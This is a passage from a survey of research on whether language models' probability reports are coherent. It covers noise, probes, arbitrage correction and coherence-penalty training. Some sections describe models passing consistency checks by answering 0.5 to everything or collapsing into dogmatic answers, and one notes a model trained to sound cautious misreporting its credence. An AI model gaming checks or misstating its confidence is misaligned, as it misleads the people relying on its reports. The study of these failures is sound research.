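| 100 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

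With one answer per question, the first two agents have the same score. Noise alone gives a positive score because a gap counts as positive whether the sum is too high or too low, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which each report is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average reports sum to exactly 1, but the sum of a single pair is off by 0.3 on average.

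Noise can also shift the average itself, and then averaging repeated answers doesn't remove the violation. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) developed the noise theory of human judgment described earlier. If a person misreads one remembered instance in ten, her estimates for three equally likely outcomes average 0.367 each and sum to 1.1, even though her memory is coherent. For a statement and its negation, the errors cancel on average if she is equally likely to misread in either direction. A sum that stays above 1 for three outcomes is therefore weaker evidence of conflicting beliefs than a sum that stays above 1 for a statement and its negation.

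Language models may not be noisy in the way Costello and Watts's simple model describes. That model implies the same variance for every event, but Zhu and Griffiths found that language models' repeated answers vary most for probabilities in the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 1, as people's do. This pattern better fits a model that draws a few samples, because samples mostly agree when an event is almost certain either way.

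### Changing the claim or only its wording

Li and colleagues' test of negation did not control for rewording. Imel and Qi do control for it in a study of three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Each of their 24 scenarios has exactly two possible outcomes, such as a red token or a blue one. The prompt gives the model a current probability for one outcome and the probabilities that four other agents report.

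To test the complement, Imel and Qi replaced "the token is red" with "the token is blue" and every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p. Both prompts contain the same information, so the two answers should sum to 1. To test rewording, they changed the sentence but kept its meaning and all the numbers. For every model, with or without evidence about which outcome had occurred, the sum's deviation from 1 was two to ten times as large as the effect of rewording. Difficulty with the word "not" can't be the whole explanation, because neither description contains it.

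Random variation explains little of the gap either. For six of the scenarios, Imel and Qi collected 80 answers to each question. When Llama could see the evidence, the sum of its single answers differed from 1 by 0.184 on average, and the sum of its 80-answer averages still differed by 0.168. When Qwen could see the evidence, it gave the same answer to each question all 80 times.

Switching to the complement is more demanding than rewording, however, because it changes every number in the prompt, which rewording leaves alone. The models may therefore have had trouble with the numbers rather than the claim. In the full set of scenarios with visible evidence, about three quarters of Qwen's and Llama's pairs summed to exactly 1, so the remaining quarter or so produced the whole average gap.

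### Subtracting the noise

In *Latent Coherence*, published in October 2026, Peter Potash ran a similar test of the law of total probability on seven frontier models. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One source, a newspaper, is either careful or careless, and the model must judge which from the records in the prompt. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

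Potash asked for each of these probabilities, including the overall chance, in a separate call so that the model never saw its other answers. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Some items gave every probability needed for the calculation, and others used only phrases such as "usually". Besides news sources, the items covered machine faults, tables of counts, and claims with several linked sub-claims about invented people and companies.

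The residual is the log odds of the model's direct answer minus the log odds of the answer that its other probabilities imply. If a model said 0.40 directly but its other answers implied 0.307, the residual would be about 0.41. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. On this scale, a change from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as one from 33 to 50 percent. Potash moved answers below 0.01 or above 0.99 to those limits because the log odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. The residual tests a single rule and does not measure a sure loss or the distance from the coherent set.

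To separate noise from persistent incoherence, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each question then has three residuals, and two formulas separate the parts:

- noise² = the average, over all questions, of the variance of the three residuals
- persistent² = the average, over all questions, of the squared mean of the three residuals, minus noise²/3

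Averaging three answers leaves a third of the noise variance, so without the subtraction even a coherent model would seem to have some persistent incoherence. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

For example, suppose one model's residuals on a question are −0.45, 0 and 0.45, and another's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their average size is 0.3 in both cases. The first model's noise is 0.45, and its persistent part is zero, because 0 − 0.2025/3 is negative. The second model's noise is only 0.1, and its persistent part is the square root of 0.09 − 0.01/3, or about 0.29. (A real estimate needs many questions.)

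The table gives the results in log odds, with 95 percent intervals for the persistent part.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
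| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The mean residual averages absolute values over 90 items in the first wording. The persistent part is a root mean square over 83 tests in three wordings, so it gives more weight to large failures. DeepSeek is almost exact on most items and far off on a few, so its persistent part can exceed its mean residual. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 miss by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, and the study can't distinguish between them. Both are significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

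GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and almost the same noise, but GLM's persistent part is 0.11 and Gemini's is 0.28. Potash concludes that GLM's incoherence is mostly instability, which averaging several answers would reduce, while Gemini's would remain. The evidence that Gemini's incoherence is persistent is good, since its interval excludes zero. The contrast with GLM is less certain, because GLM's interval runs up to 0.25 and covers the lower half of Gemini's. The tie in their mean residuals also depends on the scale, since in percentage points GLM's average gap is 4.9 and Gemini's is 3.5.

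Potash asked each wording once, so the "noise" in this study combines two of the possible sources of a violation, wording and random variation, and the formula can't separate them. The three wordings are also very similar, so a conflict that persists across them might disappear under a larger change in the question, such as a different way of telling the model to assume that the newspaper is careful.

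### Where the persistent conflicts appear

On verbal items with linked sub-claims, Gemini's average residual was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. Arithmetic was not the main problem, because no model averaged above 0.055 on synthetic items that gave every probability. Turning words into numbers wasn't the main problem either, because Gemini averaged 0.075 and Haiku 0.110 on fault-diagnosis items that described the evidence only in words.

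The persistent conflicts mostly differ from item to item. Haiku's direct answers tend to be higher than its other answers imply, by 0.14 on average, and Gemini's tend to be lower, by 0.11. These average differences account for little of either model's persistent conflict, so no fixed correction would remove it. In the items with linked sub-claims, the main claim is true only if every sub-claim is true. Haiku's tendency on these items is consistent with overestimating conjunctions, but Gemini shows the opposite tendency.

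A model can contradict itself by answering a different question from the one in the prompt. One item gave counts for 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. Potash asked how likely a randomly chosen battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share of the slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. But most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked much better. DeepSeek's answers about the two lines were all correct and implied the right answer, 0.605. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Neither model seems to have made conflicting judgments about the batteries, since 0.6735 is the right answer to a slightly different question.

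### Do conflicting answers signal errors?

Every item has a known correct probability, so Potash could compare coherence with accuracy. Within each model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a residual of at most 0.1, though GPT had only two answers above 0.5 and Opus only four.

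Part of this relationship is guaranteed. If the direct answer and the implied answer are 1 apart in log odds, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.5 or more. A large residual therefore shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Among Gemini's most incoherent answers, the direct answer was usually further from the truth, while among Haiku's and DeepSeek's, the implied answer usually was.

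Longer reasoning did not go with greater coherence. GPT and Opus used the fewest reasoning tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces before its answer), and DeepSeek, which used by far the most, came third in coherence. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a single model. Answers to the wordings that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent (the correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.13, and every interval included zero). But Potash ran each model at only one effort setting, so this comparison uses chance differences in reasoning length and doesn't show what turning reasoning off or raising the setting would do.

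### Reading probabilities from a model's activations

An investigator can use a probe instead of relying on a model's stated answers. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) as input. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, probed 12 open-weights models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements are true, some are false, and some, labeled "neither", are about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

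They trained the probes on statements with these labels, then used a second set of statements to convert the probes' scores into probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" that sum to 1. The final tests used cities, medicines and words that had not appeared in either set.

Coherence needs a new definition when statements have three possible values. Dies and colleagues paired each claim that the probe classified as true with a condition that it classified as true or neither, and applied a separate probe to the sentence "Given [condition], [claim]". Under the rule they adopted, this conditional is "neither" if the condition is false, and otherwise has the same value as the claim. The claim and the condition have nine possible combinations of values, which play the role of atoms. The three sets of probabilities are coherent if one distribution over the nine combinations reproduces them all.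 This requires four things:

- The conditional is no more likely to be true than the claim is.
- The conditional is no more likely to be false than the claim is.
- The conditional is at least as likely to be "neither" as the condition is to be false.
- The probability that the conditional is "neither" is at most the probability that the claim is "neither" plus the probability that the condition is false.

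The next table gives an invented example, with the probabilities of true, false and neither in that order.

| Sentence | From the probes | Nearest coherent set (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.949, 0.035, 0.016 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.971, 0.028, 0.001 |
| Given Oslo is in Norway, Surat is in India | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.921, 0.035, 0.044 |

The probes' outputs break the second and fourth requirements, but the root mean square of the nine changes is only about 0.014.

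Dies and colleagues also found that violations were frequent but mostly small. In every model and subject, at most 0.21 percent of pairs were exactly coherent. The median distance from coherence, measured as in the example, was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. Exact coherence is rare partly because the probes assign probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a claim has a 0.02 probability of being false, the conditional breaks the second requirement whenever its own probability of being false exceeds 0.02.

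The distances look smaller than they would on the scales used earlier because a root mean square over nine numbers is a third of the ordinary L2 distance. The medians correspond to L2 distances of about 0.05 to 0.19. Dies and colleagues also tested each pair separately, and they note that this can't show that one distribution fits all of a model's probabilities.

### What a trained probe can show

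A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones, but not that the model uses this information when it answers, or that a probe output of 0.9 is the model's credence. Dies and colleagues trained their probes to predict the correct labels, not the model's answers, so after the conversion to probabilities, 0.9 means roughly that nine in ten statements with similar activations are true. They therefore describe the outputs as estimates of the model's support for a statement, not as direct observations of a credence.

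Training the probes also affects how coherent the model appears. The labels for the conditionals follow the same rule as the coherence test, so two probes that always predicted the right label with certainty would be perfectly coherent, whatever the model's own judgments were. Imperfect probes can conflict even if the model's judgments don't. Small distances may therefore be due as much to accurate probes as to coherent models, which could be one reason the clear-cut facts about cities gave the smallest distances.

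The results here also depend on the probe. A second type of probe gave similar distances, but a third, simpler type generally gave larger ones. Another version of the method probes the two statements joined by "and". Reversing their order changed the estimated conditional probabilities, although "A and B" and "B and A" are logically equivalent. Dies and colleagues trained a separate probe for each order, and they don't take the difference as evidence that the model's beliefs depend on word order.

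Some evidence suggests that the probes detect something connected with the model's behaviour. For each claim that a probe classified as true, Dies and colleagues calculated the share of conditions under which the probe's support for it stayed above a threshold. They then asked the model whether the claim was true and challenged its answer three times, with questions such as "Are you sure about that?" Among claims to which the probe gave almost equal probabilities, the model's answers shifted more on average for those with less stable support in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the effects were mostly small, and the 95 percent interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. A stronger test would alter the activations that the probe relies on and check whether the model's answers change to match.

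## Can a language model's forecasts be improved by making them coherent?

We can make a language model's forecasts coherent by projecting its answers onto the nearest coherent credences, or by training it to give coherent answers. Projection guarantees a better total score over the whole event set, by the theorem of Predd and colleagues, but not a better forecast for any particular event. A model trained for coherence can learn to avoid contradictions without learning anything about the world.

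### A market that moves its prices

In late 2024, Paleka and colleagues measured the incoherence of language models and tried to correct it. They treat a model's probabilities as opening prices in a market where trades move the prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives ln q − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. In both cases, this is the improvement in the logarithmic score from replacing p with q. Their measure of incoherence, called the violation, is the largest total improvement the trader can guarantee over a group of related questions. The stakes need no cap because moving a price further adds less and less to her possible gain and more and more to her possible loss.

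For reports p on a claim and n on its negation, the violation is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

Reports of 0.5 and 0.51 give a violation of about 0.0001, and reports of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but these reports have a violation of 0.057 because the logarithmic score penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. For event sets without conditional questions, the trader's best prices are the KL projection, and her guaranteed gain is the KL divergence. The weather reports therefore have a violation of about 0.05.

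### Do more consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini with ten kinds of check. Even o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation checks. They measured accuracy on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. The table shows how closely violations correlated with Brier scores across models, excluding models that did worse than answering 0.5 every time. A positive number means that less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

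| Predictor of the Brier score | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A)P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on a conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general academic exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the overall violation predicted it only slightly better than scores on an exam unrelated to forecasting. Another measure, which compares each violation with what random sampling error would produce, predicted accuracy better, with overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

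Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may be better at both consistency and forecasting, so these correlations don't show that making a model more consistent would improve its forecasts. Potash found a link between incoherence and error within single models too, but a conflict between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Correcting one forecast at a time

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster to test whether making a model's forecasts coherent improves them. Given a question, it generates logically related questions, asks the model each one separately, adjusts the resulting probabilities to remove any arbitrage, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question.

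The corrected forecasts can still conflict, because the program compares each question with a different group of related ones. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The program returns about 0.55 for the original question but about 0.65 for the first rewording. Applying the program repeatedly to its own output reduces such conflicts, but with all ten checks, each round multiplies the number of model calls per question by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that even with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, the cost per question would be about 2 cents for one round and $2,500 for four.

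They therefore tried only three checks. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average violations and Brier score on the news questions, before correction and after four rounds of correction using a single check.

| Result | Uncorrected | Negation | Rewording | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Rewording violation | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
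| Conjunction violation | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Conditional probability violation | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Average over ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of its own rule, but the effects on other rules varied. Correcting with negation made conjunction violations almost six times as large and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting with total probability lowered the average violation on all ten checks, although the share of negation checks that GPT-4o-mini failed rose from 43 to 53 percent.

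Two of the corrections improved the Brier score, but Paleka and colleagues don't consider the gains reliable. The gain from the correction based on the law of total probability may also have little to do with coherence. For that correction, the model has to estimate how likely the event is if something else happens and if it doesn't, and a model told to think about those possibilities before forecasting might do just as well. Paleka and colleagues recommend that comparison but didn't run it.

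The loss of accuracy after correcting with negation is consistent with the dominance theorem because the Brier scores cover only the original questions. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and the program changes the 0.8 to 0.67. If the event happens, its Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.11, while the negation's score, which isn't counted, improves from 0.25 to 0.11. The loss of accuracy suggests that GPT-4o-mini judged the negated questions less accurately than the originals.

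*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a test that projected a small model's answers to factual questions onto the coherent set. Reconciling claims with their negations raised the share of correct answers from 52.7 to 61.2 percent, while giving two versions of a question the same probability lowered it from 50.0 to 46.8 percent. The test counted correct answers instead of using the Brier score, so the theorem doesn't apply. Still, the two studies together give no reason to expect that correcting for one particular rule will generally help.

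### Training on coherence or on outcomes

Correction has to be repeated for every new question, whereas training could change how the model answers all of them. Andrews describes several attempts. Betz and Richardson (2023) found that language models trained on synthetic data became more coherent when trained further on their own outputs. Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed giving forecasting models an extra reward for consistency. Kim and colleagues (2026) used a self-consistency loss to reduce violations of the martingale property, which requires a forecaster's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for how its forecasts turned out, but its consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark still fell.

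Andrews proposes using the sure loss as a training penalty, which would require no outcomes or human ratings. Andrews and Sarkar have tested the measurement on 15 models, but Andrews's proposal included no training experiments.

The cap on total stakes could make training with this penalty slow. Because of Staffel's swamping problem, the penalty would respond only to the worst of several unrelated conflicts in a batch, whereas one based on the L1 distance would respond to all of them at once.

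Dragonevskiy, who proposes a similar penalty, argues that more data and larger models won't remove all incoherence. Suppose half the texts on some topic come from an author who always asserts a claim and half from one who always denies it. The first author writes formally 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. A bettor can use formal language to sell the model a £1 ticket on the claim for 80 pence, then use informal language to buy the ticket back for 20 pence, and keep 60 pence.

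Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who is writing, which could be offered as a defense of the model, but replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Ordinary training on text never compares a model's answers to the same question in two contexts, so a developer who wants them to agree has to add that comparison. The argument applies to a model trained only to predict text, and it doesn't show how much of this incoherence remains after developers train the model to answer questions.

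### Does better calibration make a model coherent?

Developers already try to improve models' calibration, but Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that this doesn't make the models coherent. A model that is right 40 percent of the time and always reports 40 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it reports this confidence in each of four different answers to one question, the probabilities add up to 160 percent.

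Their tests, called C1, cover three kinds of property. The structural tests check three rules of probability:

- The probabilities of all the different answers to a question should add up to 1.
- Confidence in the answer to a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second, given the right answer to the first.
- Confidence in the two-step answer shouldn't exceed confidence in the second step alone, given the right answer to the first.

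Other tests check whether rewording changes the confidence, whether it is calibrated, and whether correct answers get more of it than wrong ones.

Matta and colleagues applied the tests to a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 1. The model broke few of the rules for two-step questions, since 1 times 1 is 1, but the sum of its probabilities for different answers to the same question exceeded 1 by about 5 on average. Matta and colleagues also measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. This measure was much better calibrated, but in 31 percent of cases confidence was higher for the two-step question than for its easier second step.

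That figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose someone is asked where the director of a film was born. She is wrongly sure that Ann directed it and knows where Ann was born, so she is confident in her answer. If she then learns from the supposedly easier question that Ben directed it, she may have no idea where he was born. Her drop in confidence is coherent because she has new information. The share of sampled answers that agree may also differ from the model's credence, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge.

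They conclude that changes that improve calibration leave structural violations as they were, but their results are more mixed. Telling Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average error on the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144, but hardly changed its sensitivity to rewording. A version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 instead of 0.365), but its error on the product rule was 15 percent higher, and it no longer gave correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. Each comparison used one pair of systems and 200 questions per task. The results suggest that coherence can either improve or worsen when calibration improves.

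### Coherent answers that are uninformative or dogmatic

Training on coherence alone can fail more badly, because a model's answers can satisfy every rule of probability and still be useless. Suppose the true chances in the weather example are 0.9 for rain, 0.3 for wind and 0.3 for both. The table compares four sets of reports.

| Reports for rain, wind and both | Sure loss | Average Brier total |
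|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Nearest coherent set: 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Every atom equally likely: 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Certain of rain without wind: 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

A penalty based on the sure loss would score the last three sets as equally good, and the last two as better than the original reports. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can pass their checks on negation, rewording and total probability by answering 0.5 to everything. They expect many different checks to be difficult to pass without a consistent model of the world. The model would at least have to work out how the questions are related, but it could still pass any number of checks by treating every atom as equally likely.

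Dragonevskiy's training experiments produced both kinds of failure. Dragonevskiy trained some copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, only to answer factual questions correctly. Other copies also received a penalty equal to the sure loss on pairs made up of a claim and its negation, and on pairs that posed the same claim as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. A later experiment added the Brier score on claims whose truth was known.

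| Result on new questions | Before training | Facts only (10 runs) | Facts and penalty (4 runs) | Facts, penalty and Brier score (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median sure loss, negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Average sure loss, two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Correct on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Correct on chains of reasoning | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

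With the penalty but no Brier score, two of the four runs became coherent but lost accuracy, and their answers to the reasoning questions were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found that the model collapsed in two ways, either giving everything a probability of 0.5 or giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but not with the facts.

Adding the Brier score largely prevented this, and eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The improvement may not be due to the Brier score alone, because the later experiment also reduced the weight of the penalty and kept the best saved version of each model, judged partly by its accuracy on separate questions. Four further runs with the penalty at its original weight also remained accurate, so the lower weight isn't the whole explanation, but the choice of saved versions could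 be part of it.

Training with the Brier score alone reduced the sure loss on negations to 0.118, but the loss between the two formats was 0.137, no better than after training on facts alone. Adding the penalty made the model far more coherent and reduced its accuracy little, if at all. Accuracy on factual questions rose from 83.2 to 84.8 percent, but that is within the variation between runs, so this experiment doesn't show that coherence made the model more accurate.

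Training on facts alone made the model less coherent on questions about transitive relations (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C), raising its average sure loss from about 0.004 to 0.020. Chandak and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewarding good forecasts also reduced violations. Differences in the models, the questions or the kind of reward could explain the contrasting results.

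The version of the training that worked wasn't label-free, because it needed correct answers for the Brier score. This is compatible with Andrews's proposal, which adds the penalty to other training signals. The dominance theorem implies that coherence and accuracy don't conflict at the optimum. For questions that won't resolve for years, a developer would have to rely on what the model learned from questions with known answers.

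The penalty and Brier score also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, where the average sure loss on negations fell from 0.221 to 0.076. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, one of four runs fell to 51 percent accuracy on facts, though a few exploratory runs with different weights avoided this. All the questions came from templates, and Dragonevskiy has not tested whether the gains extend to ordinary text. The paper has one author and has not been externally peer reviewed.

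Dogmatic answers can also make a model look coherent even without this training. Qwen2.5-7B had a median sure loss of only 0.0001 before training, but it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as a sensible forecaster would be. To check for dogmatism, an investigator can compare a model's confidence on questions it could know the answer to with its confidence on questions it couldn't.

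A model might also learn the particular checks used in training without becoming coherent in general. Paleka and colleagues suggest training an adversary to find checks the model will fail. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version, in which a small network divided its stakes among four genuine Dutch books and four fakes without being told which were which. It learned to put 75 percent on the genuine ones, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against the exact penalty. Such an adversary makes it harder for a model to pass by learning a fixed list of checks, but it can't win anything from a model that answers 0.5 to every claim and its negation.

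## Is the nearest coherent probability function what the model believes?

Someone who corrects a model's forecasts only needs the corrected numbers to be useful. It is a further claim that the nearest coherent probabilities are what the model believed all along, and that its incoherent reports expressed this belief badly. Given the weather reports of 0.9 for rain, 0.2 for wind and 0.4 for both, we could say any of four things about the model's credences:

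- The coherent approximation is the credence. Under L2, the model has a credence of 0.3 in wind and 0.3 in both, although it reported neither number.
- The reports are the credences. The model has a credence of 0.2 in wind and 0.4 in both, so its beliefs really are incoherent.
- The credence is whatever state best predicts the model's answers and choices. This might be 0.25 for wind and 0.35 for both, for example, and it need not be coherent.
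- There is no credence. The model outputs a number for each question, but no single state lies behind the numbers.

Andrews and Sarkar don't choose between the four cases. They treat coherence as a property of responses, which may not match a model's "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense. A bettor doesn't need to choose, since she wins the same amount in each case. But the choice matters for judging whether a model is honest, because a report of 0.2 for wind is honest if the model's credence is 0.2 and misleading if it is 0.3.

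### Choosing the most reasonable interpretation

One argument for the coherent approximation adapts a proposal from David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974). Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in any situation, and have to work out what he believes and wants. Behaviour alone doesn't settle this. If Karl takes an umbrella, he may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want to look eccentric. Lewis therefore added principles for choosing between interpretations. Karl's attitudes should give him good reasons for what he does and be roughly the ones that someone with his evidence and history ought to have. Philosophers call this approach interpretationism.

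A model's reports are behaviour too, and many different credences could have produced them, given suitable mistakes in reporting. Coherent credences are more reasonable than incoherent ones, so we should attribute coherent credences to the model. Among these, we should pick the ones that require the smallest mistakes, which are the ones nearest to the reports. (Lewis was not writing about projections, so this last step is an addition to his argument.)

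The argument assumes that the model's beliefs explain its reports. But its aims, or whatever functions as aims in a model, could explain them instead. A model trained to sound cautious may report 0.7 when everything else it does fits a credence of 0.95.

The argument also assumes that coherence matters more than other kinds of reasonableness. For Joshua, who knows the chances of his biased coin, Lewis's principles favour credences of 0.2 and 0.8 over the nearest coherent set. Those principles also don't imply that the distance between two numbers measures how unreasonable a mistake is. It may be more plausible that a model badly misread one question than that it slightly misreported fifty answers.

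### Reports as noisy measurements

A surveyor who measures the three angles of a triangle may get readings that add up to 181 degrees. The true angles must add up to 180, so she subtracts a third of a degree from each. According to the measurement argument, a model's reports are likewise imperfect readings of a coherent state. If the errors are independent and come from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the L2 projection is the maximum-likelihood estimate of that state.

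A surveyor can rely on a theorem of geometry, but no theorem guarantees that a model's credences are coherent, so the measurement argument has to assume it. If a coherent state does exist, the L2 projection is never further from it than the reports are, whatever the errors look like, by the same geometry that guarantees a better Brier total. The projection can still be far from that state, though, so the argument must also assume something about the errors.

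For example, suppose a model has coherent credences of 0.9 in rain, 0.05 in snow and 0.05 in a dry day. It reports them as the Bayesian sampler described earlier would, with five samples and a prior of strength 1, which pulls every report towards 0.5.

| Outcome | Credence | Average report | L2 projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.900 | 0.786 | 0.738 |
| Snow | 0.050 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| Dry | 0.050 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

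The projection is closer to the credences overall, but it moves the estimate for rain further from the credence. Asking each question a thousand times wouldn't help, because the averages settle on the values in the third column. An investigator who knew how the sampler works could recover the credences exactly by multiplying each average by 7, subtracting 1 and dividing by 5. She couldn't work out this correction from coherence alone.

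With only two outcomes, the same pull would not make the reports incoherent. Credences of 0.95 in rain and 0.05 in no rain would produce average reports of 0.82 and 0.18, which sum to 1, so the projection would not change them.

A similar problem arises when a model persistently answers the wrong question, as DeepSeek did in Potash's item about batteries. Treating all its answers to that item as noisy readings and projecting them would generally move some correct answers away from the truth to accommodate the wrong one.

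Matta and colleagues explain that a violation of the axioms shows that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the readout doesn't reflect them faithfully, but not which. They suggest that if a readout gives the same result when we reword the question and the axioms still fail, we can attribute the failure to the beliefs. This inference fails for the model in the table. How far its reports are pulled towards the middle depends only on the credence, so rewording a question doesn't change its average report. Its average reports for the three outcomes sum to 1.14, even though its credences are coherent.

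Each readout needs its own assumption. A stated probability reflects a credence only if the model can detect its own uncertainty and put the right number on it. Estimating a credence from how often the model gives an answer over many samples assumes that this frequency equals the credence. Matta and colleagues point out that the variation between samples comes from the random choice of words, which is not the same as uncertainty about the world. For example, lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random the choices are) can make a model repeat one answer nearly every time, even though the model has learned nothing that could make it more confident.

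### Adding a question that agrees with the others

Suppose the investigator in the weather example also asks about rain without wind, and the model reports 0.5. This agrees with its reports for rain and for rain with wind, since 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The nearest coherent set still changes, because the L2 projection of the original reports implied 0.6 for rain without wind.

To find the new projection, let a be the probability of both and b the probability of rain without wind. The report for wind is too low, so wind without rain gets a probability of zero and wind also has probability a. Rain has probability a + b. We minimise

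(a + b − 0.9)² + (a − 0.2)² + (a − 0.4)² + (b − 0.5)².

The distance is smallest when 3a + b = 1.5 and a + 2b = 1.4, so a is 0.32 and b is 0.54. The table shows how the extra question affects the result under this distance and the others.

| Distance | Wind, three reports | Wind, four reports | Rain, three reports | Rain, four reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
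| L2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| L∞ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| KL | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

If the L2 projection is what the model believes, its credence in rain fell from 0.90 to 0.86 because someone asked one more question. The model may have answered that question in a separate chat, which had no effect on the state that produced the first three reports. If the extra question had instead been about wind without rain, and the model had answered 0, the projection would not have changed. The choice of distance raises the same difficulty. Under L1, the model's credence in wind would have been indeterminate before the extra question and exactly 0.4 afterwards.

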